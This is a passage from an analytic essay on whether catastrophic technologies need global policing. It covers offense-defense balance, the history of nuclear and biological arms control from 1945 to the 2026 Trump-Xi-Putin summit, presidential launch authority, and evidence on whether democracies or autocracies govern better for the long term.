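A vulnerability ends once people can afford protection against it. Cheap vaccines, good masks and filtered air might make an engineered germ survivable without anyone wearing a surveillance tag, in which case the germ would not be a type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom's claim that such a vulnerability needs intensive policing is therefore true almost by definition, and the real dispute is over whether a weapon with no adequate defence is possible.

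*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have a large advantage over defenders in biology, because a germ copies itself while researchers are still working on a cure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

Computer security is less clear. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a finding by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that when attackers and defenders both invest little, investing more tends to help the attackers. This may change with enough investment, since a defender who can close every gap leaves an attacker nothing to find. But the same tools often serve both sides. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) points out that an AI system that tests a network for weaknesses can help its owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. It proposes giving defenders better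 access to such systems. This applies the idea of differential technological development to who can use a technology, for cases where nobody can separate its good uses from its bad ones.

Defences could make worldwide policing unnecessary only if they succeeded in every field where a catastrophic weapon might appear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives this as a reason for pessimism about relying on them. If there were five such fields, and defences had an independent 90% chance of being good enough in each, the chance of success in all five would be only 59%. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking whether attackers or defenders are ahead is probably not very useful, because the aim is to help defenders either way. That is sensible advice for this year's budget, but it leaves open whether defences will ever be enough for leaders to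 do without worldwide policing.

### Looking into the urn

Ćirković would rather identify dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. He proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that governments can steer research away from the dangerous ones. He compares this to repairing a car, which seems hopeless to an owner who sees thousands of parts but is routine for a mechanic who knows how they fit together. Engineers can already work out some of what known physics permits long before anyone can build it.

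A mechanic, though, repairs a machine that somebody has already designed. Ćirković answers the worry about complexity by listing experts who wrongly declared things impossible, and puts the burden of proof on sceptics. Those experts' mistakes don't show that this map is feasible. The map could also be dangerous, since it would show the apocalyptic residual where to look. Its makers would face Szilard's problem, because publishing the map would spread the knowledge, while keeping it secret would prevent the public from checking whether the bans based on it were justified.

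A rough map would still be useful, and differential technological development can't work without one. Bostrom allows for this by imagining balls whose textures give some clue to their colour, so he and Ćirković disagree less than it first appears. He also thinks it may be prudent to begin with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, governments could track key materials, check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, and have a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Such measures would not stop a danger from an unexpected field, and they might not work for ever. But a government could introduce them within a few years, and a later parliament could repeal them.

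## What did leaders achieve in controlling nuclear and biological weapons?

Nuclear and biological weapons are the closest real cases to the dangerous discoveries that Bostrom imagined. Since 1945, leaders have made agreements, without a world government, that moved nuclear testing underground, helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine, and cut the world's stock of warheads by more than four-fifths from its peak in 1986. But they never put nuclear weapons under international control, as some of them had first hoped, and the treaty banning biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly running an enormous programme to make them.

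### Attlee and Stimson in September 1945

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill privately rejected telling the world about the atomic bomb to seek a treaty on its control. A year later Roosevelt was dead, Churchill had lost an election, and the United States had used the bomb to destroy two Japanese cities.

In August 1945 Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, wrote in a cabinet memorandum that "only a bold course can save civilization" (reproduced in *Wasn't Attlee wrong?*). On 25 September he wrote to President Harry Truman that an enemy could now destroy the centre of a great nation without warning, and that America and Britain could not expect to remain the only countries able to do so. He warned that if states went on treating one another as before, they would sooner or later use the bomb to destroy each other. He believed the survival of civilisation therefore depended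 on the statesmen of the great powers, who would have to rethink what counted as a national interest. Attlee added that if he had to plan for a warlike world, he ought to tell the British to live underground.

Attlee described the duty of high office much as Jonas later would, but he offered Truman no detailed plan for carrying it out. Two weeks earlier, the US Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had sent Truman such a plan. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) proposed that America consult Britain and then approach the Soviet Union directly. America would stop making bombs if the other two agreed not to make any. It would also lock away its existing bombs, provided that nobody used one in war without the consent of all three governments. France, China and the United Nations could join later.

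Stimson guessed that the Soviets would need between four and twenty years to learn to build a bomb. He cared much less about the date than about whether they would be willing partners by then. He admitted that he was gambling on their good faith, and that an early approach might speed up their work a little. But he thought it riskier to keep negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", because that would make them suspicious and drive them into a secret arms race.

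In July, Stimson advised Truman to consider carefully whether America could safely share the discovery before the Soviet Union put its promised constitution into effect. By September, he had concluded that any demand for internal reform would make the Soviets resentful and an agreement less likely.

The main weakness of Stimson's plan was that it included no way to detect cheating. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb three weeks before Stimson wrote, and the historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted one whatever the Americans did. So the plan would probably have failed. But trying it would have done little harm, because the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 without the cooperation Stimson had proposed, at the early end of the range he had predicted.

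Truman never tried Stimson's proposal for direct talks with the Soviets. Stimson's successor, Robert Patterson, supported it in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, but Truman preferred a plan by the engineer Vannevar Bush for talks at the United Nations. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office of scientific information, this spared Truman and Secretary of State James Byrnes from dealing with the Soviets directly on matters of substance. Stimson had warned against this course because he expected Moscow to ignore a debate among many small nations.

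Attlee went to Washington in November. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Sharing the Secret*, he wanted the Security Council to control the bomb and dismissed Truman's hope of simply outlawing it. Attlee, Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, then signed a declaration, quoted in *Cablegram from Addison to Chifley*, that called for a United Nations commission to work out proposals.

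### The plans of 1946

The American government now needed a proposal. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired a committee to develop one, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, led its expert advisers. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential of these advisers.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 started from a problem with inspection. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. An inspector would have to judge the owners' intentions, and they could divert a little material whenever he wasn't looking.

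The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed taking dangerous nuclear work away from national governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive isotopes, under licence. Inspection would be much simpler, because any enrichment plant that did not belong to the authority would be illegal, whatever its owners said it was for.

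The authority would also spread its plants around the world. A government that seized the plants on its territory would still need months to make bombs, and other countries would have plants of their own. The report did not specify a punishment, on the view that early warning was the best protection it could offer.

Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. In June 1946 Baruch added punishment for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment. America would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months. He also wanted to keep the veto.

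Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open their mines to foreigners and give up their research while America kept its bombs, but Gromyko's would have required America to destroy its bombs in return for a promise. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

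Historians often blame the plan's failure on Baruch's attack on the veto. Acheson thought that the attack added nothing and made Soviet agreement even less likely, and he was probably right, because punishing a great power means war whatever the voting rules are. But a world authority with real power needed the consent of the governments it would have restrained. Stalin would have had difficulty accepting even the milder version, which required his police state to let foreign managers and inspectors work on its territory.

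Attlee soon had to respond to the failure. Truman, in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, recalled Attlee's fear that a bill before Congress would stop Americans from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. The bill became law in August 1946, and in January 1947 Attlee and a handful of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. He had told Truman that civilisation depended on a new kind of politics, but he concluded that Britain should be armed without such a change.

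### Russell's case for a threat

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted America to use its brief atomic monopoly to create a world government. Soon after Hiroshima, he predicted an atomic war between America and the Soviet Union in which "very little will be left at the end" (*BRACERS Record Detail for 80530*). On 9 October 1945 he sent Attlee an article called "What America Could Do with the Atomic Bomb", with a covering letter stressing the "overwhelming importance of the matter" (*BRACERS Record Detail for 56847*). Attlee thanked him two days later.

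Russell argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1946 that armed and independent states would eventually fight, and that once several of them had atomic bombs, such a war would ruin civilisation. He thought only a world government with a monopoly of the most powerful weapons could prevent this. He wanted America to invite the Soviet Union to help form one and, if it refused, to apply pressure up to the point of risking war. He expected the Soviets to give way, but thought that if they did not, a war fought while only one side had the bomb would be less terrible than a later one.

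Russell's argument resembles the exception Jonas allowed, which permits a great risk to avert a terrible future, and it shows how dangerous that exception can be. Based on a forecast, Russell was recommending a threat to kill huge numbers of people. The threat might not have worked, because America had few usable bombs in 1946 and the Red Army could have invaded western Europe. A world government that began this way would have had little legitimacy, and nobody outside America could have restrained it.

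Russell's argument depended on the American nuclear monopoly, so it no longer applied once the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. He spent much of the 1950s and 1960s campaigning for nuclear disarmament.

### Narrower bargains

Leaders had more success once they tried to control one nuclear activity at a time instead of all of them at once. In the early 1960s nuclear tests in the open air were spreading radioactive fallout around the world, and researchers were finding strontium-90 in children's teeth. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that America would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. American, British and Soviet negotiators then agreed in under two weeks to ban tests in the air, in space and under water.

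Kennedy himself made the first concession towards the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, then won over his generals and the Senate. He defended the treaty on television partly for the sake of babies "who may be born long after we are gone". The treaty needed no inspectors because each country could detect the banned tests with its own instruments. Underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes. Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered two or three, so the negotiators left underground testing legal. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

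The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more ambitious. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognised five nuclear powers and required its members to pursue disarmament talks in good faith. The idea owed a lot to Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, who began pressing for it at the United Nations in 1958. His success counts against Stimson's low opinion of small nations. But Moscow would not tolerate a planned NATO nuclear fleet that included West Germany, and the treaty became possible only after President Lyndon Johnson gave up that plan.

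In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. Many countries felt safe under American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Inspectors working under the treaty missed a secret programme in Iraq before 1991, partly because they visited only sites that Iraq had declared.

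In November 1969 President Richard Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, which required neither a treaty nor a vote in Congress. Circumstances favoured the decision. An army test of nerve gas in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep the year before, and the biologist Matthew Meselson had been lobbying Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger. Officials also thought that germs were slow and unpredictable weapons that America, with its nuclear arsenal, did not need. Because germs are cheap enough for poorer countries to use as weapons, America stood to gain if those countries gave them up too. Nixon therefore gave up little, though governments often keep weapons programmes that are no more useful.

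The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons for every country that joined, but it provided no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the treaty and then expanded their weapons programme. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, ran much of it, including work on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the real cause only in 1992.

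In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and discussed scrapping all their nuclear weapons within ten years, going well beyond what their governments had planned. They reached no agreement because Gorbachev insisted that work on Reagan's planned space-based missile shield be confined to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. In 1987 they signed a treaty to eliminate land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and their countries destroyed 2,692 of them.

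Gorbachev had a failing economy and good reason to save money, but so did the Soviet leaders just before him. Unlike them, he let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases and a missile factory. Reagan's main contribution was political. His record as an anti-communist made it hard for American conservatives to call the deal weak.

The four treaties differed a great deal in how much a cheat would have had to hide.

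| Treaty | What a cheat had to hide | Who could look | Known or alleged cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban (1963) | A nuclear explosion above ground | Any country with suitable instruments | Little, apart from radioactive leaks from underground tests |
| Non-proliferation (1968) | Plants that make bomb material | International inspectors, at first mainly at declared sites | Iraq, Libya and North Korea |
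| Biological weapons (1972) | Part of a laboratory or vaccine factory | Nobody | The Soviet Union, on a huge scale |
| Missiles (1987) | Missiles, launchers and factories | The other side's inspectors, until 2001 | America accused Russia of testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019 |

The record mostly supports the Russian proverb Reagan liked, "trust, but verify", over Stimson's claim that the only way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him. In the same years, Soviet leaders kept the nuclear test ban, which other countries could verify, and broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody could verify.

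### One person's authority to launch

Leaders also gained a frightening new power over the use of nuclear weapons. Presidential control began as a limit on the generals when Truman ordered on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express permission. A British telegram described in Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office* portrays him on 14 August considering a third attack, hours before Japan's surrender notice reached him.

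Nuclear missiles can cross the world in half an hour, and an American president can order a strike without the agreement of Congress, the cabinet or the defence secretary. Officers check that the order is genuine but do not judge whether it is wise. They should refuse an illegal order, but they would have only minutes to decide whether it was legal.

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. Legislators have to authorise a conventional war and soldiers have to fight it, so many people can refuse. A nuclear strike needs very few people and can kill millions who never had a say. Scarry thinks the American Constitution protects against such power by giving Congress the right to declare war and by spreading military force among the population through a right to bear arms. She concludes that nuclear weapons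 bypass both protections and that governments should abolish them.

Her reading of the right to bear arms is unusual, but her point about Congress is hard to dismiss. In 1974, while facing impeachment, Nixon reportedly told members of Congress that he could pick up a telephone and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, later said he had asked commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. Schlesinger had no legal power to overrule the president, so this safeguard depended on him exceeding his authority.

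Defenders of deterrence reply that nuclear weapons keep the peace only if an enemy believes America will use them. If Congress had to vote first, an enemy might hope to destroy Washington before the vote. One elected person who is always within reach can respond in time, and voters at least choose that person. On this view, dividing the authority would make the country formally more democratic but nuclear war more likely. The political scientist Robert Dahl, by contrast, regarded the control of nuclear weapons as a case of guardianship.

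The reply justifies a quick response to an attack much better than it justifies letting one person start a nuclear war. Missiles on submarines would survive a surprise attack, so even retaliation need not always begin within minutes. The main difficulty with requiring a vote is that some American allies rely on a promise that the United States will use nuclear weapons first if a conventional invasion is about to overwhelm them, and that promise is less believable if it depends on a vote. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a milder reform, which would require the defence secretary and the attorney general to certify an order to strike first. This would slow a first strike somewhat, but it would prevent a president from starting a nuclear war alone.

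### Arms control in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), it had restricted each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, though he promised to respect the limits.

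Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if America did too. President Donald Trump turned him down, as the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts. The two countries did restore high-level military talks. Some reports described an informal deal to observe the limits for six months, but a Kremlin spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) found an informal extension hard to imagine.

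The American government argued that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense because it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons. China answered that its arsenal is far smaller. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads each for America and Russia, and a projection of about 1,000 for China by 2030. Both positions are reasonable, but together they produce the same deadlock as in 1946, with each side waiting for the other to move.

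The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but it is also in trouble. In May its 191 members ended a four-week review without agreement for the third time running, while America and Iran argued over Iran's nuclear programme (WTOP News, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). Negotiators had already dropped a direct call for America and Russia to begin talks on replacing New START (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). The 2015 and 2022 reviews also broke down over a single regional issue (Goodman, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026).

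SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that all nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernise their arsenals in 2025. The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* (2026) reports SIPRI's estimate that there were 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026, about 4,000 of them deployed on missiles and aircraft.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China held the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers, in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, traces these words to a speech Reagan gave in 1984. The leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'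 from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Putin acknowledged the declaration was not binding, and that Trump and Xi favoured guardrails for AI.

The declaration is weaker than a 2022 statement in which the same three countries, with Britain and France, also endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's own statement left out China's usual demand that America and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which is a small sign of movement.

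Some modest steps look possible. America and Russia still follow several Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that America, Russia and China could agree to warn one another before launching certain missiles. China has such an agreement with Russia, and it voluntarily warned America before firing test missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. China could also open a crisis centre like the ones America and Russia staff day and night. On 11 September 2001 these centres helped reassure the Kremlin that America's military alert was not aimed at Russia.

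### How much was luck?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but political leaders may deserve less credit for this than it seems. In two incidents, the outcome may have depended on military officers who were not following a plan made by political leaders. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire, and an officer named Vasili Arkhipov talked him out of it. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

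Eighty-one years without nuclear war is limited evidence of safety. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding war for the whole period would have been about 44%. At 0.1% a year it would have been about 92%, and at 3% about 8%. The record therefore makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the risk was small or moderate. Russell may have been wrong that war was nearly certain without a world government, or the world may have been lucky.

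It is just as hard to say how much the leaders mattered. The few agreements were mostly between the same two rivals, and each came when circumstances already favoured it. Gorbachev is the best evidence that an individual can make a difference, since his predecessors faced much the same economy and did not admit American inspectors. But we cannot know whether a different general secretary would have done the same in the 1980s.

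The nuclear agreements also relied on bomb material being hard to make and on the plants that make it being large and fairly easy to find, neither of which any leader arranged. Inspectors would have had nothing useful to count if Szilard's bomb had needed only glass and a battery.

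## Do strong rulers protect the long term better than democracies?

Heilbroner and Jonas feared that only a ruler who didn't need votes could make people accept sacrifices for the future. The nuclear record cannot show whether they were right, because elected governments and the Soviet dictatorship signed the same treaties. Research on disasters, economic growth and pollution allows better comparisons. It confirms that democracies often neglect the future, but gives little reason to expect strong rulers to do better in general. It also suggests that the worst of them would do far more harm.

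### Dahl and the guardians

Few citizens understand missile guidance or reactor design, so it can seem sensible to hand power over such technology to those who do. Robert Dahl took this argument seriously, writing in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), he asked whether citizens should therefore let guardians rule.

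*Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985), a version of the argument that Dahl delivered in Chile under General Pinochet's dictatorship, begins with the case for guardianship. A guardian needs to understand which ends are good, know how to achieve them, and have the virtue to pursue the public's interest rather than his own. Supporters believe that the scientists, officers and strategists who manage nuclear weapons come close enough to this standard, or that a country could train people who would. Dahl refused to dismiss the idea merely because brutal regimes had used it as an excuse, since he said that democratic ideals would have to be dismissed for the same reason.

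Dahl replied that the hardest nuclear decisions are moral. They include whether a country may threaten to kill millions of people to deter an attack, whether it should retaliate after its own cities have been destroyed, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. An expert in blast damage has no special skill at answering these questions, and he suspected that such work might even dull a person's moral sense.

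He also thought technical knowledge was less reliable than it looked. When America fitted its missiles with several separately aimed warheads, critics used little more than common sense to predict that the Soviets would do the same. They did, and arms control became harder. In 1982 the command that warns America of a missile attack still had no dependable emergency power supply. An official who looked after the nuclear briefcase under presidents from Johnson to Carter recalled that no new president had received more than a memo about its contents.

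Dahl's most original argument is that experts may be able to estimate some of the probabilities involved in a policy, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide which risk to accept. Suppose one strategy has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if it fails, nearly every American will die. Another is much less likely to prevent war, but if it fails, about a quarter of the population will die. Jonas tried to settle this kind of choice with a rule against gambling with humanity. A defender of guardianship could fairly answer Dahl that voters have no special insight into the choice either, but if experts are no better at it than anyone else, their expertise is no reason to give them the final say.

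Elected governments already delegate many decisions to experts, and they can take that power back. Unelected guardians would hold power permanently, so people could remove a bad one only by revolution. Dahl thought twentieth-century authoritarian regimes had shown that power corrupts rulers, that subordinates distort the information they pass up, and that nobody has found a good way to select guardians or dismiss those who fail. He recommended choosing the system whose worst outcome is least bad, and he preferred democracy on that test.

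Dahl also argued that a people who can make mistakes can learn from them. That works for tax policy, but not for a mistake that kills everyone. For the most dangerous technologies, it matters more which system makes fewer of the worst mistakes, and Dahl's general reasoning can't settle which one does.

### What American voters reward

The best-known evidence that voters discourage foresight comes from research on natural disaster spending. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared how more than 3,000 American counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with what the federal government had spent there in the three years before each election. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, and allowed for each county's usual loyalties and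 for national swings.

Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Over roughly the same period, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra estimated the cost of this neglect from the effect of preparedness spending on later damage. They found that spending 1% more over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%. On average, the extra 1% cost $6.7 million and avoided $49.4 million of damage, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within a single term. Including savings in later terms, discounted for interest and for flood walls wearing out, raised their estimate to about $15 per dollar spent.

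The $15 figure is imprecise. Given the estimate's standard error, each dollar spent could plausibly save anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 within one term. The figure is also an average, and governments presumably pay for the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would probably save less. But even a saving of $1.60 would cover the cost.

"Myopic" is a slightly misleading word for these voters. Spending in the year before an election affected them no more than spending over three years did. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris, so they may value money they can see arriving. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study that attributed opposition to preparedness to poor information rather than a lack of experience with disasters. An elected government can give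 people better information.

Voters will sometimes pay for protection once a danger becomes vivid. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Support reached 67% in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little directly. This fits Jonas's hope that smaller disasters would frighten people in time, but the fear tends to fade. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government set out to strengthen the city's defences by 1978, but it still hadn't finished when Katrina arrived in 2005.

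Healy and Malhotra studied only one democracy, so their study could not show whether a dictator would have built the flood walls. MacKenzie (2013), in *Future Publics*, lists four reasons scholars give for democratic short-termism: short electoral cycles, voters' immediate concerns, powerful groups that want quick results, and future people's lack of a voice in politics. Abolishing elections would remove the first, but it would not remove the powerful groups or give future people a voice.

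### When elected governments pay in advance

Some democracies do accept costs now for benefits that are decades away. In *Governing for the Long Term*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs (2011) studied public pensions in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany to find the conditions that make this possible. He identified three obstacles: voters may punish a government for the immediate cost, the distant benefit is uncertain, and the government may lack the institutional capacity to carry the policy through. In the policy scholar Jonathan Boston's summary of the argument, governments invest when they feel electorally safe, expect good returns and have that capacity.

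Jacobs describes Canada's 1998 pension reform as "committing to investment". Contributions rose from 5.6% of covered earnings in 1996 to 9.9% in 2003, and an independent board invested the surplus, making that money harder for later politicians to spend. A divided opposition reduced the electoral risk for the governing Liberals, who won again in 2000.

Pensions are a favourable case, because actuaries can count the people who will soon retire and most contributors expect to collect the benefit themselves. Neither is true of protection against an accident that may never happen. Still, Jacobs (2016) stresses in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* that democracies differ substantially in their willingness to invest. Reformers could therefore copy the democracies that do it well instead of replacing democracy.

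### Rulers who died in office

If strong rulers can do more for the future than elected ones, a change of ruler should matter more in an autocracy. This is hard to test because a failing economy can bring down a leader, and the new leader may deserve no credit if growth then improves. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. Such deaths usually have nothing to do with the state of the economy. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after, and checked whether the changes were larger than that country's usual variation.

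The changes were larger in autocracies, but Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature to get in the ruler's way. They estimated that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. (If leaders' quality follows a bell curve, about one in six is at least that good and one in six at least that far below average.)

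Suppose income per person grows by 2% a year under an average autocrat. After ten years it would be 22% higher, compared with 49% higher under the better autocrat and 1% lower under an autocrat equally far below average.

The test measures how much growth changed after a leader died, not whether it improved. Across all 57 deaths, the average change was almost exactly zero, because some successors did better and others did worse. A ruler whom nobody can stop can take both good and ruinous policies further. The test also compares each ruler with his successor, who was often another autocrat, so it can't show which system is better. Only 22 of the leaders were democrats, too few to rule out a modest effect among them.

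In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, which forced peasants into communes and had them make steel in backyard furnaces. The policy demanded a huge sacrifice in the present for a richer future, which elected governments supposedly can't do. Local officials who were afraid to disappoint their superiors exaggerated their harvests enormously, and the state took grain based on the false figures. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. Estimates of deaths in the resulting famine range from about 15 million to more than 45 million.

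China's economic growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death in 1976, according to Jones and Olken. Deng Xiaoping, who took charge in 1978, is a good example in favor of strong rulers. But the Chinese people had no way to choose Deng over Mao, whose 27-year rule ended only when he died.

Successes like Deng's also seem rarer than failures. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, compared 1,268 leaders in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They divided the leaders into fifths by average growth during their time in office.

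| Growth while in office | Share of autocrats | Share of democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest fifth | 27% | 14% |
| Second-slowest fifth | 21% | 19% |
| Middle fifth | 17% | 23% |
| Second-fastest fifth | 17% | 23% |
| Fastest fifth | 18% | 21% |

By chance alone, about 2.5% of autocrats would look significantly better than average and 2.5% significantly worse. Rizio and Skali found that 3.3% looked significantly better, which could easily be luck, but 6.8% looked significantly worse, which is too many to be luck. The successful autocrats also mostly inherited growth that had begun before they took power, while growth fell after the unsuccessful ones took over.

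Part of the gap between democracies and autocracies may have other causes, since poor and violent countries are more likely to have autocrats in the first place. Rizio and Skali also classified countries that mix democratic and autocratic features as autocracies. But their results make it hard to believe that autocrats' successes generally make up for their failures.

### Clean air and climate promises

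Climate policy is a better measure of a government's concern for the future than economic growth, because it requires sacrifices now for benefits that mostly come later, while a government can raise growth by letting factories poison rivers. On climate, the answer depends on whether one looks at commitments or emissions. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer (2009) compared 185 countries in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* and found that democracies made stronger commitments on climate change, but that democracy's effect on emissions was ambiguous. In *The Limits of Democracy in Tackling Climate Change*, Marina Povitkina (2018) found that more democratic countries emitted less carbon dioxide only where corruption was low.

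Both studies compared countries that differ in many other ways. Democracies tend to be rich, and rich people drive and fly more. But rich countries can also afford cleaner technology, and they import goods whose pollution is counted in the country that made them. No statistical adjustment fully removes the effects of these differences.

Political scientists use the term *authoritarian environmentalism* for environmental policy that a few officials make and enforce with little public participation. China is the main example. Bruce Gilley (2012) concluded in *Authoritarian Environmentalism and China's Response to Climate Change* that the approach was better at producing policies than results.

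China has since made impressive progress against smog. After severe smog in Beijing in January 2013, the government set strict targets, and by 2020 fine-particle pollution across the country had fallen by about 40%. But some local officials met their targets crudely. In the winter of 2017, officials in parts of northern China removed coal stoves before gas heating was ready, and some pupils in Hebei province had lessons outdoors because it was warmer in the sun than in their classrooms.

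The central government also had to find out how dirty the air was. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) found that reported levels of larger particles immediately rose by 35% when automatic monitors replaced readings that local officials could alter. Even a powerful government had been working from false figures, as Mao had with grain, though this time it corrected the problem.

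China's climate record is more mixed. The country produces nearly a third of the world's carbon dioxide. In 2024 it installed a record amount of solar power and also started building more coal power than in any year since 2015. In a November 2025 analysis for Carbon Brief, Lauri Myllyvirta found that China's emissions had been flat or falling for 18 months. Two months earlier, President Xi Jinping had promised to cut them by 7–10% from their peak by 2035.

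President Trump ordered America out of the Paris climate agreement in January 2025, for the second time. Elections let one government undo another's long-term policy, which is a real weakness. But Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990, under governments of both main parties, and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Russia has had a strong ruler for most of this century and has done little about climate change. China's leaders also wanted to dominate the market for solar panels and batteries, so an autocracy without that ambition might not have followed the same policy.

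### Rare catastrophes

None of these comparisons directly tests how governments handle a technology that could kill millions. Economists can compare growth across many countries and years, but there has been no nuclear war between great powers and no engineered pandemic. Jones and Olken had a milder form of this problem when they studied whether war changed after a leader's death. They found no change, but warned that wars were probably too rare for their test to detect one.

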